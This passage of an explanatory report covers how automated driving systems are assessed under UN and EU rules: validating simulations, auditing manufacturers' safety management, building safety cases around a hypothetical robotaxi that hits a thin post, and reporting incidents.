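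The manufacturer should therefore apply the tolerance to every run and treat optimistic errors as more serious than pessimistic ones. It can either correct the radar model and check it against new track runs, or exclude motorcycles from the toolchain's scope and test motorcycle scenarios physically. It also has to fix the late detection, which is a fault in the ADS itself. Setting the tolerance in advance prevents the manufacturer from choosing 0.4 seconds after seeing the results and passing all six runs.

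### Why dry runs say little about rain

Even if all six runs had matched, they would provide little evidence that the simulation is accurate in rain. Water reduces tyre grip, and drops can obscure a camera's view or scatter a lidar's laser light. Runs in dry conditions do not test the parts of the models that represent these effects. If a wet road limited braking to 4 m/s², for instance, the gap needed in the cut-in would grow from 13 metres to about 18, not counting any delay in detection.

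It is also hard to tell whether artificial rain is realistic. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that the stated rainfall intensity is not enough to show that a perception test is usable. The same number of millimetres per hour can consist of many small drops or fewer large ones, and the two affect a sensor differently. The paper calls for checking whether the artificial rain resembles real rain and whether the perception system responds to them in the same way.

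Some extrapolation is unavoidable, since the purpose of a simulator is to cover cases that nobody has tested. Certifiers in other industries accept this. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) describes how the Swedish research institute RISE certifies scaffolding. RISE loads an 8-metre section until it fails, and accepts the computer model if its predicted failure load and deformations are within 10% of the measured values. It then uses the model to calculate the strength of a 24-metre scaffold, which contains the same kinds of parts and joints. Rain, however, introduces effects that were absent from the dry runs, so a manufacturer that wants to use simulation for rain needs validation runs in rain.

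### What researchers have measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, selected from 4,195 publications. About three quarters of the studies tried to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic. The measures used fell into four families: sensor data, ADS behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Although 94% of the studies reported some form of validation or measurement, only 61, about a quarter, used measures from more than one family.

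This is a serious limitation for safety assessment. A study may show that simulated camera images look more realistic without showing that the simulated vehicle brakes at the same moment as it would in reality. Even a study that measures both has not necessarily shown that the more realistic images made the braking match. The review also cites cases where different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and where failures found in simulation only partly recurred on the physical platform.

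*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes a study in which Daza and colleagues ran the same planning and control system in the CARLA simulator and on a real road. They compared driving behaviour directly, using signals such as steering angle, sideways error and sideways acceleration, and measured similarity with Pearson correlation and maximum normalised cross-correlation.

Both measures show whether two signals have a similar shape, but they can miss errors that matter for safety. If a simulation overestimated every minimum TTC by exactly half a second, the Pearson correlation would still be perfect. Maximum cross-correlation finds the best match after shifting one signal in time, so it can hide a delay such as the one in the motorcycle example. A manufacturer that uses these measures should also report the size of the errors and any time shift.

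### What the assessor can check

Under the EU rules, the approval authority examines the manufacturer's documents and may physically test the complete toolchain. It can therefore choose a cut-in that the manufacturer did not use for validation, have the vehicle drive it and compare the result with the simulation. This is a stronger check than repeating a published run, because the manufacturer could not have tuned the model to the new cut-in.

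The UN Regulation also provides for confirmatory tests, in which the assessor checks the manufacturer's results. GlobalAutoRegs summarises two proposals from April 2026. SAE's proposed guidance would let an assessor also request evidence from additional scenarios, and the European Commission's proposal would allow virtual confirmatory tests within the toolchain's scope and capability. A virtual repeat can reveal a misreported result or a wrong setting. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's own toolchain, the repeat will reproduce its modelling errors, and in the example it would again give 1.52 seconds for the motorcycle.

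### The dispute over prescriptive rules

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation called the draft GTR's simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive" in its February 2026 letter. It objected in particular that they sometimes cover the qualifications of individual staff. In its view, this contradicts the draft's commitment to performance-based rules and goes beyond the 1998 Agreement, which provides for performance requirements and test procedures. The Alliance asked for requirements scaled to risk and warned that detailed process rules would add cost without a matching gain in safety.

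The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, by contrast, supported the draft's focus on performance-based requirements (AAMVA, 2026).

Regulators have a practical reason to check the process. Santandrea and colleagues explain that certifiers usually receive written reports rather than the model itself, which they often have to treat as a black box. Certifiers also cannot employ experts in every simulation tool. Comparing a simulation with track runs checks it at only a few points, so confidence in the thousands of other simulated runs depends partly on how the manufacturer manages its models, data and staff.

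Santandrea and colleagues also describe a comparison in which several laboratories assessed steel beams under fire loads, some with physical tests and others with simulations. Although both groups followed the applicable regulations and standards, the simulated results varied more and were less conservative than the physical ones in about 13% of cases. The researchers pointed out that accredited test laboratories must have quality controls, while the certification rules set no equivalent requirements for simulation providers. They did not conclude that physical tests are inherently more reliable.

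An authority can check staff competence without a list of approved degrees. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer must explain how it applies the quality-management standard ISO 9001 or something similar, and the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its staff with its own. A similar proposal for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers show why they have confidence in their staff, for example through training, supervision and records of experience, without having to meet prescribed qualifications or role profiles. This would answer much of the industry's objection if it becomes part of the final guidance.

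It would not settle how accurate a simulation must be. Santandrea and colleagues report that engineers working on the scaffolding models struggled to set suitable credibility requirements without help from regulators. The EU rules let the manufacturer set the tolerance, provided it justifies the choice, so two authorities could accept different tolerances for the same manoeuvre.

The same questions have come up in talks on allowing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones under other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom and the European Commission based their proposal on the new ADS regulation, while OICA presented its own "multi-layer approach". Participants have yet to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins and the qualifications assessors should have.

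## Auditing the manufacturer and monitoring vehicles in service

NATM uses simulation, track tests and road tests to assess how a vehicle drives, an audit to assess its manufacturer, and in-service monitoring to follow the vehicle after release. The new regulations rely more on the audit and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, as Japan's co-chair told WP.29 in March 2026.

The assessor must judge whether the manufacturer has good reasons to believe its vehicle is safe and would notice if those reasons no longer held.

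### What the auditor examines

According to Connected Automated Driving, the SMS must cover development, production, deployment and monitoring after release, and the manufacturer must submit it to an audit. AAMVA, the association of American vehicle administrators, wants NHTSA to adopt these provisions, especially those on clear responsibilities, a process for finding and reducing hazards, and traceable records of safety decisions. It also asks NHTSA to clarify what it expects when a manufacturer updates an ADS or changes its ODD.

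An auditor can test all this by picking a few hazards and following each one through the company's records:

| Part of the SMS | What the auditor wants to know | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Who can stop a release, and how independent that person is | A past release that the safety team delayed |
| Hazard identification | How the company finds hazards that its first analysis missed | A hazard log with the date and origin of each entry |
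| Risk control | Whether each hazard has a countermeasure, an owner and a test | The path from one hazard to a design change and a test result |
| Change management | What engineers recheck after an update or a change to the ODD | The impact analysis for a recent update |
| Internal audit | Whether staff follow the procedures and managers fix what auditors find | Earlier findings, with the dates of the fixes |

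A company can have all the right documents and still manage safety badly. Some changes proposed to the UN's draft guidance in July 2026 would make this harder to detect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, one proposal would replace the expectation that manufacturers develop competence through structured training with a request for training plans. Another would replace a reference to "effective" communication channels with one to their existence. Auditors in different countries can easily agree on whether a plan exists, but a plan is weak evidence that staff are competent.

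The audit also has to cover suppliers, who often build much of an ADS. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment requires manufacturers to extend most of their SMS obligations to every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the system, for example through contracts or a quality management system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that manufacturers often cannot see far down the supply chain, and contracts and intellectual property rights may prevent suppliers from sharing documents.

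The United Kingdom has raised the option of approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, as UN rules already allow for parts such as tyres and lamps. One audit of the supplier could then serve several carmakers. The British paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also lists drawbacks: regulators would struggle to divide the requirements, companies might withhold information from one another, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible.

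Manufacturers also worry about repeated audits. In September 2026, OICA and two other industry associations objected to a proposal that the same authority certify a company's management systems and approve its vehicles. They argued that this would lead to two or three approvals of the same management system. In October, the European Commission proposed harmonising the audit rules and having authorities recognise one another's SMS certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

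### From a claim to its evidence

Unlike the SMS, which concerns the company, the safety case concerns a particular ADS. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

A hypothetical robotaxi has no steering wheel and picks up passengers in car parks. Its manufacturer claims that, at up to 8 km/h in a car park, the taxi stops before it hits a fixed object.

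The argument begins with the stopping distance. At 8 km/h, the taxi travels 0.56 metres during the 0.25 seconds before the brakes take full effect. Braking at 6 m/s² takes another 0.41 metres, which makes about 1 metre in total. On wet ground, where it might brake at only 4 m/s², it needs about 1.2 metres. The main claim therefore depends on three others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
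| The taxi detects fixed objects from at least 1.2 m away | 600 approaches to 12 kinds of object, including pillars, barriers and kerbs; shortest detection distance 1.6 m |
| It stops within 1.2 m of detecting one | 60 stops from 8 km/h on dry and wet ground; longest 1.2 m |
| It stays safe if a sensor fails | Tests in which engineers disconnect each sensor in turn and the taxi stops or refuses to start |

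The weak point is generalizing from 12 kinds of object to all fixed objects. An assessor should ask how the manufacturer chose the 12 kinds and which other fixed objects are thinner or lower than all of them.

Under the EU rules for automated valet parking, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Some of the collision tests use this object. The system must also avoid obstacles in its path, but a thin post is not a road user, so a car could pass those tests and still fail to detect one.

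The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases but objects to a prescribed structure of claims, arguments and evidence. Many manufacturers have organised their safety work differently, and rearranging it would cost money without necessarily making the vehicle safer. The Alliance also wants the regulation to separate the argument that an ADS is safe from the proof that it complies with each rule. The distinction matters because an automated taxi could pass every prescribed test and still hit a post.

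### The debt to functional safety

Functional safety deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers list the ways electronic systems could fail and rate each resulting hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver could prevent the harm. The higher the combined rating, the stricter the development process must be. An empty robotaxi has no driver, so its manufacturer cannot use a driver's reactions to justify a lower rating.

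The tests with disconnected sensors belong to this tradition. ISO 21448 extends the analysis to hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, if a working radar cannot detect a thin post, repairing the radar or adding an identical one will not help.

AAMVA says the GTR's SMS requirements align well with both standards and extend them to developing and deploying an ADS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this overlap duplication and wants regulators to accept compliance with existing standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management, wherever those standards cover the same subject as the GTR. Manufacturers would then have less work to do on hazard analysis, but they would still need a separate process for reporting to authorities.

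In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed adding an "AI management system" that would cover training data, model development and changes to models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would avoid both product-specific AI tests and new approvals each time a model changes. Authorities would rely even more on the manufacturer's processes.

### The debt to aviation

The SMS and occurrence reporting both have close parallels in aviation. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, requires countries to run mandatory incident-reporting systems. It also requires airlines and other aviation service providers to have a formal process for recording hazards, acting on them and giving feedback.

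*AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting*, guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), gives a person up to 72 hours to report an occurrence to their organisation, which then has up to 72 hours to report it to the authority. If the consequences are immediate and particularly severe, the authority expects to be told at once, for example by telephone.

OICA objected that manufacturers lack casualty data. At GRVA in May 2023, a European Commission expert replied that various parties would take part in reporting, as they already did in aviation, and called this good practice for safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS assessment methods* (2023). Canada's co-chair defended the amount of data by saying that consumers expect certainty, but acknowledged that who should receive it was still undecided.

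The comparison with aviation is weaker for noticing problems. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can each report something the others missed. A robotaxi may be empty, and any passengers may not recognise a near miss. The manufacturer's software therefore has to detect most events, and the manufacturer then reports on its own product. Private owners are also harder to supervise than airlines. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed dividing responsibilities between operators and manufacturers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That would suit a taxi fleet better than privately owned cars.

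### What manufacturers must report

The UN rules distinguish between critical and significant occurrences. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report in the draft GTR:

- prompt notification of critical occurrences;
- short-term reports on critical and significant occurrences;
- periodic reports on broader trends.

The critical category includes collisions. In the January 2026 draft, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the thresholds included an injury that needs "medical attention" and damage that leads to a "tow away". The Alliance objected that the definition of a significant occurrence was broad and lacked numerical limits. The GTR amendments of 15 May, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, did not address these points.

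A manufacturer may also have to report an event without a collision, such as an ADS failing to bring the vehicle to a safe state in the way its safety case describes. Some situations remain unclear, such as when another car hits a vehicle that stopped in a dangerous place, because the choice of stopping place may have contributed to the crash. In July 2026, the experts left that situation for the next phase of their work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

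The on-board recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), helps investigators reconstruct what happened. The May proposal called for recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. GRVA adopted a revised version that month, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The recordings create privacy risks. In 2023, OICA asked regulators to avoid collecting the same data through both the recorder and the reports.

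Crashes are too rare to provide much early warning, so manufacturers also need to track near misses and risky behaviour. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Because normal driving is so much more common than crashing, even a low rate of false alarms could produce far more false warnings than real ones.

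### A slow collision, step by step

Suppose the robotaxi enters a car park at 8 km/h and approaches a thin, knee-high post. It detects the post only 0.8 metres away, brakes, and hits the post at about 5 km/h. Nobody is hurt, but the impact breaks a radar behind the bumper. The taxi cannot drive safely without the radar and has no steering wheel, so the operator has it towed.

The incident counts as a critical occurrence under the January thresholds because a vehicle was towed. The manufacturer promptly notifies the authority, then submits a short-term report.

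**Investigation.** Seven seconds of images cover about the last 15 metres of the approach and show the post in plain view. The fault log shows that every sensor was working before the impact, so the problem falls under ISO 21448. Engineers find that the software had misclassified the post as a painted line. Finding such a cause could be much harder in an end-to-end AI system. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and manufacturers consulted by Japan agreed that finding root causes is important, but also considered the UN Regulation generally suitable for such systems.

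The manufacturer restricts its taxis to 5 km/h in car parks until it has a fix. At that speed they need about 0.5 metres to stop on dry ground and 0.6 metres on wet ground, so a detection distance of 0.8 metres is enough. If the manufacturer could not find a safe speed, it could remotely disable driving in car parks. For failures that affect a whole fleet, the European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan.

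Engineers add new scenarios to the catalogue, with posts of different heights, widths and colours. Before they rely on simulation, they check that it reproduces the late detection.

The manufacturer retrains the detection software, repeats the original 600 approaches and adds new ones with posts. It then updates the safety case and lifts the speed limit.

A guidance proposal from April 2026 sought to clarify this link between monitoring, analysis and system updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

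A single incident report does not show how often that kind of collision happens. Ten collisions in 20,000 car-park visits would be far more worrying than ten in 2 million. Consumer Reports therefore wants American manufacturers to report how many miles their systems drive. It also wants each incident report to state whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain (ODD), whether a relevant system had failed and whether a remote operator was involved.

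### Are the thresholds too low?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation used almost the same example to argue that the thresholds cover trivial events. A minor collision can damage a sensor and leave a modern vehicle undrivable. "Medical attention" could also include getting a bandage at a pharmacy. The Alliance recommended using the thresholds in NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order.

That would exclude the bandage but not the robotaxi. The NHTSA order also lists tow-aways as a trigger, along with deaths, airbag deployments, collisions with vulnerable road users and injuries that send someone to hospital.

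A tow is still a poor measure of severity. Under the EU rules for valet parking, a driver may switch a stopped car to manual mode and drive it away, so a car with a steering wheel might avoid a tow that a car without one would need after the same impact. Minor collisions can also reveal serious faults. Software that misclassifies a post as a painted line might also misclassify a person lying on the ground. A short standard form for minor collisions would reduce the reporting work without losing this information. The European Commission's October proposals include objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

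### The conflict with self-certification

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to process rules for the SMS and the safety case, as it had for simulation, arguing that such rules set no minimum level of performance. It also described reviewing a safety case before deployment as a form of type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the infrastructure to carry out. The Alliance still supported adopting the GTR.

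Each country decides how to adopt the GTR, which leaves room for a compromise. The Alliance suggested putting any safety case requirement in a separate American regulation on documentation, under which NHTSA would conduct audits but not require approval before sale.

Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It proposed that either NHTSA or independent experts assess the manufacturer's claims. An expert review could fit within self-certification if the manufacturer remained responsible for certifying the vehicle.

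The objection about minimum performance is correct, but fixed tests have a similar gap, because they set a minimum only for the situations they include. The robotaxi, for example, passed 600 approaches but hit the first thin post it met. The Alliance's concern about lawsuits is harder to answer. American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents, so a doubt that an engineer records in a safety case may be used as evidence against their employer. The Alliance asked for legal protection for such analyses. Without it, manufacturers have a reason to write less candid safety cases.

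### Who can judge a safety case?

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also claimed that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft GTR envisaged. It noted that the draft set no time limit for a review and no procedure for appeals.

The UN Regulation requires a granting authority to have the right skills, but it does not supply the specialists. AAMVA wants independent third parties to review safety cases in the United States. The Alliance would accept reviewers from inside the company if they are organisationally separate from the development team, as ISO 26262 allows. Internal reviewers know the system better but depend on the company for their jobs. The Alliance also asked what qualifications reviewers would need, and who would be liable if they approved a safety case that later proved wrong.

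The UN's draft guidance should help less experienced assessors. It explains how to structure a safety case and run confirmatory tests, and it includes reporting templates that define the thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In July 2026, experts worked through nearly 60 requests to change the draft. Under one proposed passage, manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful human driver" standard, taking national differences into account. The guidance creates no new obligations, so authorities could still reach different conclusions from the same safety case.

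### What the public can see

AAMVA called for manufacturers to publish summaries of their safety cases, while protecting confidential business information, and to update the safety cases as operating data come in. It also wants public data on near misses, traffic violations, software updates and changes to the ODD. Finally, it wants an international database of incidents that authorities can search for patterns. If collisions like the one with the post had also happened in two other countries, authorities could use the database to find the connection.

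The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warned that a safety case represents years of engineering work and could reveal design choices to competitors. It asked for confidentiality agreements with everyone who reviews one, but accepted redacted public versions "where appropriate". The robotaxi's manufacturer, for example, could have published a list of the 12 kinds of object it used in its tests without revealing how its detection software works. A car park operator could then have seen that the list did not include thin posts.
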